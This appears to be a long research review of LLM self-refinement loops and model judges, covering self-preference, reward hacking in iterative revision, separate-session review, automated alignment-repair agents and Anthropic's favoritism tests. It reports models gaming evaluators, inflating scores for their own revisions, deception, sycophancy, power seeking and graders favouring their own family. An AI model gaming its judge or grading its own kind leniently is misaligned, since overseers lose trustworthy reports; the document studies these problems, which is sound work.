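For translations, scores ran from 0 (perfect) down to −25, with 5 points off for a major error and 1 for a minor one. An automatic comparison with a reference translation usually supplied the true score. As a check, a graduate student also scored 50 translations from Yoruba into English from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth:

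| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in any of the three models. In one case, the correct translation was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 first wrote "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" and scored this −11, as did the human rater. Two revisions later, GPT-4 wrote "non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" and scored the sentence 0, while the human score was still −11. The revisions became more fluent according to a separate automatic measure, but the translations did not become more accurate.

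A model can also improve its work while overestimating the improvement. On the word-list task, GPT-3.5 used every word in about 2% of its first texts and in about 20% after five rounds, but its own estimate of its success rose much faster.

It is less clear that self-preference caused the growing bias. Keeping only the revisions that score higher would inflate the scores even with an impartial judge. Suppose a model writes a summary and ten revisions, all equally good, and the judge's scores are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The summary with the highest score will then appear about 1.6 points better than it is. Selection can have a large effect. In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.75 points when it wrote one translation, and 20.9 points for the translation it chose as its favorite out of 32.

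A further test gives some support to self-preference. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each paraphrase translations from a separate translation system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. After paraphrasing, quality fell but all three models' bias rose, and the models treated their own rewording as an improvement. But no model judged another model's paraphrases, so the models may favour paraphrased text regardless of its source.

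### The same judge with and without the conversation

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the cause in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, a model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, then the same model acting as author rewrote it. Twenty-three annotators with a background in the humanities then scored the essays using the same rubric. Three annotators read each essay, and none saw two versions of the same one.

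When GPT-3.5 filled both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The human annotators saw continuing improvement only in grammar and punctuation. Their scores for depth, detail and style leveled off after one revision or declined.

The most informative comparison used a second GPT-3.5 judge that saw one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts and feedback. Its scores stayed close to the human scores. If GPT-3.5 favoured its own writing in general, this judge should have inflated the scores too, because it was the same model reading the same essays, so the inflation seems to have come from taking part in the revision.

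Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw one round, and diverged further when both saw three. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the difference between the judge's and human scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. That is plausible, but with 23 essays per setting, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The divergence was milder with GPT-4, and the human scores for its essays were rising again by the end.

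In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol draft patents and revise them for four rounds, with or without reports from a separately run judge. At the lowest reasoning setting, the judge's score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with the reports and to 6.33 without them, so most of the gain came from revision itself. The extra 0.38 points are hard to interpret because the judge that wrote the reports also gave the final scores.

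A patent attorney scored 22 of the drafts. The judge's overall scores were on average 1.85 points higher than the attorney's, though both ranked the drafts similarly (correlation 0.72). On the strength of the legal claims, they agreed on the average score but hardly at all on which drafts were stronger (correlation 0.10). A developer could follow the judge's advice on claims for many rounds without an attorney seeing any improvement.

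Training a model on an evaluator's scores can produce a more extreme version of this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward kept rising after its accuracy had collapsed, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator scored highly. Including known answers for 1% of the training prompts prevented the collapse.

Judges do not always become lenient toward revised text. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that research agents' revised reports failed criteria that their first reports had met. Two of the researchers checked 30 of these criteria and agreed with the judge at least 95% of the time on both versions. They checked only criteria that the judge had marked as failed after revision, so they could have missed failures that the judge had wrongly passed.

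### Do authors reject good corrections?

Self-preference might also lead a model to refuse good corrections to its own draft. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. They used the checkable instructions in IFEval, on which *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* had found some self-preference in grading.

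For each draft that broke an instruction, they found one small edit that repaired it without breaking any other instruction, according to IFEval's official checker. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation. A model from a different family made the same decision in a new conversation, where the prompt called the text only "a draft response". Neither model knew that a program had verified the edit. Each decided three times, and the table gives the average rejection rates:

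| Author of the draft | Drafts | Author rejected (%) | Fresh model rejected (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7 | 8.8 | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5 | 15.8 | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8 | 29.8 | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4 | 43.6 | −28.2 |
| All | 85 | 15.3 | 20.4 | −5.1 |

A positive gap would mean that authors resist corrections to their own work. The overall gap was −5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so authors were at least as willing to accept the edits as fresh models were. In an earlier pilot with 27 drafts, both accepted 84% of edits.

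The main weakness is that each author model is compared with a different model. All four author models rejected about 15% of edits, while the fresh models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, so the gaps depend mostly on how strict the fresh models were. The gap is about +4 points for the GPT and Gemini drafts together and about −20 for the Claude and Llama drafts. Guey and Bougault recommend having every other family judge each draft. Another option would be to use the same model in a new conversation, which would change the context without changing the judge's strictness.

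The researchers chose mid-tier models because frontier models make too few errors on IFEval, so the result may not hold for the strongest models. It also may not hold for changes of style or argument, where a model has more room to prefer its own version. The researchers estimate that the smallest effect the study could reliably rule out was about 13 points.

When authors rejected an edit, 38 of their 39 stated reasons described a flaw in it. One edit, for example, added a required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. Some of these rejections may have been right, because the checker tested only whether the text followed the instructions, not whether the poem was good. A model's stated reason may also differ from what determined its choice.

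The experiment leaves a large part of the original argument untested. An author that accepts good edits could still accept bad ones, especially its own. The first pilot produced no harmful edits, and the later tests measured only decisions about good ones. A loop overstates progress when it approves worthless or harmful fixes, and a low rejection rate for good fixes is little evidence of how often this happens.

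There is other evidence that models will criticize their own work. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) asked models to justify every change in working patches that they or a closely related model had written, and to drop any change they could not justify. The models dropped something from 1,540 of 6,345 patches, or 24%. It is unclear whether 24% is harsh or lenient, because no unrelated model audited the same patches.

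Models can also fail to follow good feedback for reasons unrelated to authorship. According to *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models critiques from a critic that had seen the correct answers, and the models still sometimes kept their wrong ones. *Feedback Friction* ruled out the models' confidence, familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, but did not find the cause. At the support desk, a model that still leaves out the deadline after a critic has pointed out the omission may not be favouring its own draft.

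### What an outside signal changes

The argument also assumes that nothing corrects the model's grade. Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters by having models answer questions, review their answers and try again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The table shows accuracy in percent on grade-school math (GSM8K) and everyday multiple-choice questions (CommonSenseQA):

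| Model and task | First answer | Two rounds alone | With the answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, math | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, math | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, multiple choice | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The answer key made a large difference partly because it prevented the model from changing right answers, and partly because it gave the model extra guesses when it was wrong. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that got 75.8% right and then picked at random among the remaining options would reach about 88% after two retries. GPT-3.5's 89.7% is only slightly higher, so reviewing its answers may have contributed almost nothing.

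GPT-3.5's accuracy fell because it changed many correct answers when a prompt asked it to find problems. This result doesn't support the claim that models favor their own work, since a model biased toward its first answers would keep them and its accuracy would stay the same. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. Unreliable judgment can make repeated revision harmful even if a model has no preference for its own text.

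Calling a model more times can improve accuracy without any criticism. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated math problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%. Any test of a self-correcting loop should therefore compare it with simpler methods that use the same number of calls.

Later studies mostly agree that models need outside help to revise well. *RefineBench* (2025) tested models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Most gained little from five turns of self-refinement but improved significantly with feedback. Reasoning models tended to keep fixing the aspects they had addressed first. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, self-feedback lowered every model's results. Llama 3.2 3B improved with feedback from a much larger Llama model, but the 1B version did not, so a model must also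 be capable enough to use the feedback.

Stronger models can fix more by themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the issues in naturally occurring responses without seeing the user's feedback and 89% with it. A small model's rate rose from 26% to 53% with feedback.

Xu and colleagues found that outside feedback could work even when it was quite limited. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini reports from a program that compared each translation with a reference. The reports gave the location, type and severity of each error but not the correction. All three models' translations improved steadily, and the sentence about the mice went from −11 to −1 on the human scale in two revisions. The models were able to correct the errors once the reports showed where they were.

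In *ALE-Bench* (2025), four models spent four hours revising programs for optimization problems. They received a score after every attempt, and their average performance rose by more than 400 points. This process resembles Self-Refine, except that a program scores the attempts.

A separate model can also provide useful feedback. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge model used a rubric to choose what a response most needed, then wrote advice for one revision. Scores from a different grader, GPT-OSS 120B, rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The grader's bias toward its own model family probably doesn't explain the gains, because advice from Qwen3 30B helped more than advice from GPT-OSS 20B in every comparison. But the judge had a rubric that the writer had not seen, so the gains don't show that a model can improve its answer unaided.

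Tests that a model writes for its own work are not an outside check on it. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, researchers removed pieces of agents' patches whenever the tests the agents had written still passed. Only 86.6% of the trimmed patches still passed the task's own tests, so in about one patch in seven, the agents' tests had failed to detect the removal of necessary code. Adding the project's existing tests raised the pass rate only to 89.1%. Similarly, a model that overlooks a deadline when summarising a ticket may well write a test for the summary that doesn't check for the deadline.

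### How a lenient judge changes the count

Suppose a proposer writes 100 fixes for the support desk's prompts, of which 30 help, 50 do nothing and 20 do harm. A careful judge and a lenient one decide which to accept:

| True effect of the fix | Fixes | Careful judge accepts | Lenient judge accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helps | 30 | 24 (80%) | 27 (90%) |
| Does nothing | 50 | 25 (50%) | 35 (70%) |
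| Harms | 20 | 4 (20%) | 8 (40%) |
| Total | 100 | 53 | 70 |

The lenient judge counts 17 more fixes as improvements than the careful judge does, but only three of them help. Ten do nothing and four do harm. If a helpful fix gains as much as a harmful one loses, the net gain equals 20 helpful fixes with the careful judge and 19 with the lenient one. The loop with the lenient judge therefore reports about a third more improvements but makes slightly less progress.

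Even the careful judge overstates progress. Fewer than half of the 53 fixes it accepts help, only because it makes mistakes and most of the proposed fixes are useless or harmful. Self-preference could turn the careful judge into the lenient one, but so could a bias toward long answers or a badly written instruction. For example, one evolved code reviewer in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) had the rule "If evidence is balanced, prefer pass." Of the distinct reviewers that system used for one set of coding tasks, only the one that scored highest on cases with known answers distinguished failing patches from passing ones.

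A developer could test whether self-preference is the cause by seeing if the judge is just as lenient toward similar fixes from another model. A checker or a person would first have to identify the harmful fixes.

Checking a random sample of accepted fixes is a precaution that takes less work. Of 20 fixes that the lenient judge accepted, about eight should help, ten should do nothing and two should do harm, which is enough to show that not all 70 accepted fixes are improvements. An acceptance rule like EvalRx's goes further by requiring a minimum gain and limiting how much a fix can harm other cases.

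Having a model judge revisions can still be better than keeping them all. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a loop that kept only the revisions its judge approved won up to 72.5% of comparisons with a loop that kept every revision. The second loop's later answers were sometimes worse than its earlier ones. However, GPT-4 decided these comparisons, and it may share some of the judge's preferences. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of scientific peer review, model reviewers decided which papers to accept. Revising rejected papers in line with the reviewers' comments raised the scores of model-written papers by 0.30 points and of human-written papers by 0.36, but nobody outside the simulation confirmed that the papers had improved. The reviewers had accepted every model-written paper by the third round, but still rejected 5% of the human-written ones after six rounds.

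### Reviewing in a separate session

A developer with only one model can still have it review its work in a new conversation, without the earlier drafts, the feedback or the reasoning behind them. The results from Pan and colleagues suggest that this should help, since the GPT-3.5 judge's scores stayed close to human scores when it did not see the history.

Other experiments show that a model can be influenced by seeing its own earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model that received advice changed its answer 17.2% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33.2% when it could not. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated actions more favorably when the conversation presented them as the models' own, especially actions the models had just generated.

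Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested separate sessions directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. The same model then looked for errors in four ways. The table gives recall (the share of planted errors it found), precision (the share of its reported errors that were planted ones) and F1, which combines the two:

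| Review | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New session, sees only the work | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| New session, also sees the original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Reviewing in a new session was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the same session (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests), but not significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the study, based on the first of three runs, had reported a clear advantage over the single review as well. Song later excluded one same-session run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them.

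The comparison is also flawed because reviews in the original session were in Korean, while those in new sessions were in English. English may have helped the model reason, but the program that matched findings to planted errors used Korean keywords and may have missed some findings written in English. The data therefore support only the modest recommendation that a developer who wants a second review should run it in a new session.

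A new session also removes information that the reviewer may need. A reviewer given only the summary of a support ticket can't detect that the summary left out a deadline. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a small model given only the code patches accepted all nine that lacked a required behavior. Seeing the original request did not help in Song's experiment, but many of the planted errors there were contradictions or factual mistakes that a reviewer could find without it. In the support-ticket example, the reviewer should see the original message and the summary, but not the conversation that produced the summary.

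Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared self-checking with a separate critic on programming tasks that automatic tests graded. They used seven coding models and 17 ways of organizing the checks. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points averaged over the models, as a range across designs:

| Who checks, and when | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
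| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, following instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Agent, after reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Agent, when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Separate critic in a new context | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The critic helped more consistently, and on Terminal-Bench it raised costs by only 13% to 25%, compared with 60% to 76% for making the agent check its work again before finishing. But the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, so for most agents the comparison changed the model as well as the context. Two of the agents were also Qwen models, and the critic still raised their accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 6.7 to 19.0 points, so it could find useful faults in the work of models from its own developer. On SWE-bench, the accuracy of these two agents changed by only −1.1 to +5.7 points.

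On Terminal-Bench, however, critics that could read the agent's full record of actions helped more than critics that saw only the changes. The record may show where an agent skipped a step, and a critic that took no part in the work may be less influenced by the record than the judges in the essay experiment were.

A second review might find more errors if a different model does it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of them, compared with 42.7% for two separate reviews by Claude. But the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

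A different reviewer can also make its own mistakes. About 9% of the false alarms from the GPT and Gemini reviewers seemed to reflect gaps in their knowledge, and in most of these the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. Claude and GPT-5.4 together missed 65 of the 150 errors, so a summary that passes both reviews may still contain an error, such as a wrong deadline.

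## Repairing alignment failures with researchers and graders from one model family

Alignment failures are a model's tendencies to behave in ways its developer did not intend, such as deceiving users, flattering them or helping with dangerous requests. Fixed rules catch only some of these failures, so repair loops rely heavily on models as judges. In two projects at Anthropic, Claude models designed the repairs and other Claude models did much of the grading.

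### Starting from one bad answer

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a single example of bad behavior, such as the target model giving in when a user wrongly rejects a correct answer. The agent forms a hypothesis about which queries cause this behavior. It then varies the hypothesis, changing at most two things at a time, and records how often the target model fails on each version. These hypotheses describe where a failure occurs, whereas EvalRx's contracts state why.

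For each hypothesis, A3 generates 20 harmful queries and 20 benign counterparts. In a benign counterpart to the example, the user is right and the model should change its answer. Without these, a repair that made the model keep its answer whether or not the user was right would look like a success.

A second agent fine-tunes the target model on a mixture of this data and ordinary training data. It adjusts the mixture and the training settings across 30 attempts, aiming for a failure rate below 5% with almost no loss on capability benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 judges the responses. Its prompt includes whether the query is unsafe and what a good response would do, so its judgments depend less on its own preferences. But if A3 is wrong about what a good response would do, the judge will probably make the same mistake.

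Zhang and colleagues also tested the repaired models on outside benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7 | 70.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, after the sycophancy repair | 52.9 | 52.4 |

Both repairs carried over to tests that A3 had not written. The model repaired for sycophancy failed on only 5.3% of A3's own held-out queries, so a developer who saw only that result would think the problem was almost gone. The two sycophancy tests differ, however, so their results need not match. A3 reduced sycophancy much less in Llama 3.1 8B, by just over 2 points. That model easily lost other abilities during training, so A3 devoted 85% of the training mixture to ordinary data.

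### Agents that invent training methods

A3 chooses data and settings for a standard training method. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on agents that propose the method as well. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, each in a small open-weight model with plenty of room to improve. The last column gives the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one that the best method closed:

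| Failure | Behavior | Target model | Gap closed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal | Qwen3.5 2B | 96 |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma 2 2B | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5 2B | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67 |
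| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo 3 7B | 60 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Llama 3.2 3B | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama 3.2 3B | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo 3 7B | 39 |
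| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5 2B | 26 |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent went through these steps:

1. Read a survey of earlier research, the other agents' results, and a briefing with the names of the benchmarks and the target model's current scores.
2. Write a short paper describing a training method, the reasons it might work and the data it needs, without any results.
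3. Submit the code to a monitor, which checks it against the paper and the rules.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returns scores but no test questions.

The system freezes the paper before the evaluator runs, much as EvalRx freezes its contracts. But the paper doesn't specify a result that would refute its explanation of the failure, so a high score doesn't confirm that explanation.

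For example, the agent proposed the best method for correcting deception, which was to train the target model to give its ordinary answer even under pressure. Before this training, the model correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but may say Sydney if the user offers a tip for a pleasing answer. The agent also built pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. The agent reasoned that without these pairs, the model might learn to contradict anything a user added to a question.

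### One score from several benchmarks

Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. For benchmark $b$, the share of the gap closed is

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

and the overall score for $n$ benchmarks is the geometric mean, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$. Suppose a method raises three benchmarks from 0.5 to 0.8, from 0.6 to 0.7, and from 0.4 to 0.7. It closes 60%, 25% and 50% of the three gaps, and its overall score is the cube root of 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 42%. If the second benchmark had stayed at 0.6, the overall score would have been zero.

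This rule makes it hard to succeed by exploiting one benchmark. Chen and colleagues checked that it was necessary by having a team of agents optimize for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it worsened results on a third.

For each failure, the operating system blocked the agents from accessing a further, held-out benchmark, so keeping it hidden did not depend on their cooperation or on a model's judgment. The leading method improved on the original model's held-out score for all ten failures. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose one of the leading methods for each failure and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where it still helped.

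One held-out benchmark is a limited test. The method that a team developed on a single prompt-injection benchmark also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark for that failure, but it did badly on the other two. Anyone who checked only InjecAgent would have concluded that the method generalized.

### Why the human comparison is not direct

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven failures, from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours per idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

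The researchers don't consider this a direct comparison, because the human participants could not test and revise their ideas. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and saw each score. Picking the highest of these noisy scores also inflates the agents' result, much as picking the best-scoring revision inflated scores in the self-refinement experiments.

The scoring rule also put untested ideas at a disadvantage. A human idea that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but did nothing for the third would score zero, and its author would have no chance to correct it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. This reflects the difficulty of getting a training method right the first time more than the quality of the ideas.

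Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%. The agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the humans' figure averages all six of their ideas. The best human idea closed about 68%, which five agents took 9.7 hours to beat, and the best agent method in the main run closed 82%. Both worked mainly by training the model toward its own honest answers, so much of the agents' advantage may have come from repeated adjustment.

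In a further experiment, 30 new runs that started from a human idea reached similar scores to 30 that did not. The agents may not need human guidance, or they may soon abandon it. When five agents working on jailbreaks each started from a different human idea, after about 20 attempts their methods were no more varied than those of other teams.

### Where Claude did the grading

Several Claude models took part in the study, but they did not do all the grading:

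| Task | Who did it |
| --- | --- |
| Survey earlier research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Propose and program the methods | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Approve the code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Check that each benchmark is valid | The researchers |
| Score the alignment benchmarks | Fixed rules for some, model judges for others |
| Score knowledge, math and instruction-following | Fixed rules |
| Conduct and judge the final audits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

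The benchmarks scored by fixed rules provide the most independent evidence. Some check answers against a key, and others compare the probabilities the target model gives to different answers. The researchers read about 25 examples and 25 responses from each benchmark before accepting it.

The code review is much less independent, because the same model wrote the code and approved it. An error in how Opus 4.8 interprets a rule would probably appear in both the agent and the monitor. Claude models also searched the agents' records for rule-breaking and flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods. None of those 39 became a reported method.

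The audits used Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released for testing how models behave in realistic conversations. An auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the target model, then a separate judge model scores the transcript for misaligned behavior. In this study, Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles. As the judge, it scored the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A target model can behave well just because it notices it is being tested, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic.

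Ordinary self-preference probably didn't affect these audits much. Sonnet 4.6 was judging text from models such as Qwen and Gemma, and the monitor did not allow agents to train those models on text from Claude or any larger model. This rule also prevents preference leakage through the training data. But the Claude researcher and the Claude judge may still share an idea of what good behavior looks like.

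The audit results were weaker for deception than for prompt injection, although the best method for each closed about 80% of the gap on the benchmarks. In conversations with three turns from the auditor, the prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. A deception method from the middle of the ranking did about as well in the audit, at 5.4, so the second half of the search may have improved the benchmark scores without making the model more honest. If shared assumptions were making the audits much too favorable, the deception result would probably have been better.

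The sycophancy results are another reason to check benchmark gains with a different kind of test. In one experiment, agents could train models only with methods that a judge considered novel. They closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23% without this restriction, but the model trained with their method did worse in the audit and was barely better than the untrained model.

### Losses that the capability check missed

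Repairing an alignment failure can make a model worse at other tasks. To check for this, Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on 300 knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 math problems from GSM8K and 200 sets of instructions from IFEval. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's on at least one of these tests.

With so few questions, the intervals are wide. If the original model follows 60% of 200 sets of instructions and the trained model follows 48%, their intervals run from about 53% to 67% and from about 41% to 55%. These overlap slightly, so the method passes the check despite a 12-point loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points and can rule out only a collapse.

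The reported methods lowered instruction-following scores on IFEval in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. The repair for reward hacking, which had the highest alignment score, also lowered the math score by 10 points. Any one of these drops could be partly chance, but chance is a hard way to explain a fall in IFEval scores in all ten cases. The study's claim that the methods preserve general capability is therefore too strong, at least for following instructions.

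A paired test would have been more sensitive because both versions of a model answered the same questions. If the trained model in the example had newly failed 34 sets of instructions and newly passed 10, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.0004, even though the two intervals overlap. With an acceptance rule like EvalRx's, the developer would also have to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable.

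### Training Claude with Claude

In the main experiments, a strong model repaired much weaker ones, but developers will eventually want an existing model to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of capabilities (158 versus 156). The early version had received some training relevant to alignment, but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

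A Petri audit covering ten kinds of behavior replaced the benchmarks. If a method improves $k$ of the ten, its score is

$$\frac{k}{10}\,(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k}$$

where $c_1$ to $c_k$ are the shares of the gap it closes on those $k$. A method that closes 40% of the gap on five behaviors and does nothing for the others scores 0.5 × 40%, or 20%. The researchers rejected methods that made any behavior significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was in a test.

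After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The method used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the two procedures aren't directly comparable, because production training has to cover far more than the behaviors in this audit.

The difference of 7 points probably understates how far behind the repaired model was. Sonnet 5 optimized directly for the audit, and the researchers reported the best of more than 50 scores, whereas the released model's score was not selected this way. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would last through the further training on other tasks that a production model would normally receive.

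The study does not name the judge for this audit or make clear what the audit covered. According to the main text, it covered all ten failures in the study. However, the ten behaviors listed in the cited appendix include self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance, but not prompt injection or reward hacking.

If the judge was a Claude model, ordinary family bias would largely cancel out in comparisons of the early, repaired and released versions, because all three are forms of Opus 4.8. But the bias could grow during the repair if Sonnet 5's training data moved the model toward behavior that a Claude judge rates highly but people do not.

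Two longer runs with the same kind of audit show how easily a loop can raise a safety score by making a model refuse more harmless requests. In the first, twelve Opus 4.8 agents spent a week repairing GLM-4-32B, an open-weight model. Their best acceptable method scored 21.6%, while one that scored 48.0% failed the audit because it increased these refusals, as did 69 of the 73 rejected methods. Without the check for such refusals, the loop would have reported more than twice as much progress. In the second run, on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best acceptable method scored 38.7%, and every rejected method that scored higher also caused unnecessary refusals.

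### Anthropic's tests for favoritism

Anthropic often uses Claude models to review other Claude models' behavior before release, so it has tested them for self-preference. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes the test. Graders read records of an agent at work and scored how safely it had behaved on a ten-point scale. Some records included an unacceptable action, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. A weaker model that was not among the graders had produced all the records, but the prompt attributed each one to either Claude or another company's model, so any difference in scores came from the label.

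The table includes a later result from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners:

| Grader | Extra leniency when the label was "Claude" |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when the prompt reminded the grader that it was Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the test, but smaller |
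| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| An earlier version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |

These results are encouraging for the larger models. A bias of 0.2 points would hardly affect a result like the drop from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, though it could change the ranking of two companies' models with nearly equal scores. Sonnet 4.6, the judge in the ten-failure study, showed more favoritism than the Opus models, but this probably did little harm there because it wasn't judging Claude models.

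The test measures only the effect of a label, which Chae and colleagues also found in Claude Opus 4.7. A grader could pass the test and still favor Claude's behavior in an unlabeled record that Claude actually produced.

Favoritism can also appear outside grading. Sonnet 4.6 generally complied when researchers asked it for fictional stories about discrimination by well-known AI systems, but when the system was Claude, it often refused or wrote a story in which an investigation found Claude unbiased.

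### When researcher and judge share a blind spot

A more serious criticism than favoritism is that models from one family may make the same mistakes about what counts as good behavior, because they learn from similar data and follow similar guidelines. Suppose a Claude agent tries to make a model more honest by training it to answer awkward questions with a polite list of considerations. A Claude judge might accept these answers as honest, while a person who wanted a straight answer would find them evasive. The judge would give the answers the same score if another company's model had written them, so no test based on labels or authorship would reveal the problem.

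Anthropic acknowledges a version of this concern in the Mythos Preview card, for which Opus 4.6 scored how well several Claude models followed the constitution, Anthropic's document describing how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic cautions that a model may score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution if it reasons about a situation as its grader does. It does not think this effect is large, and cites its self-preference test of Opus 4.6. But that test varied the label on a record, which provides little evidence about whether the grader and the model reason alike.

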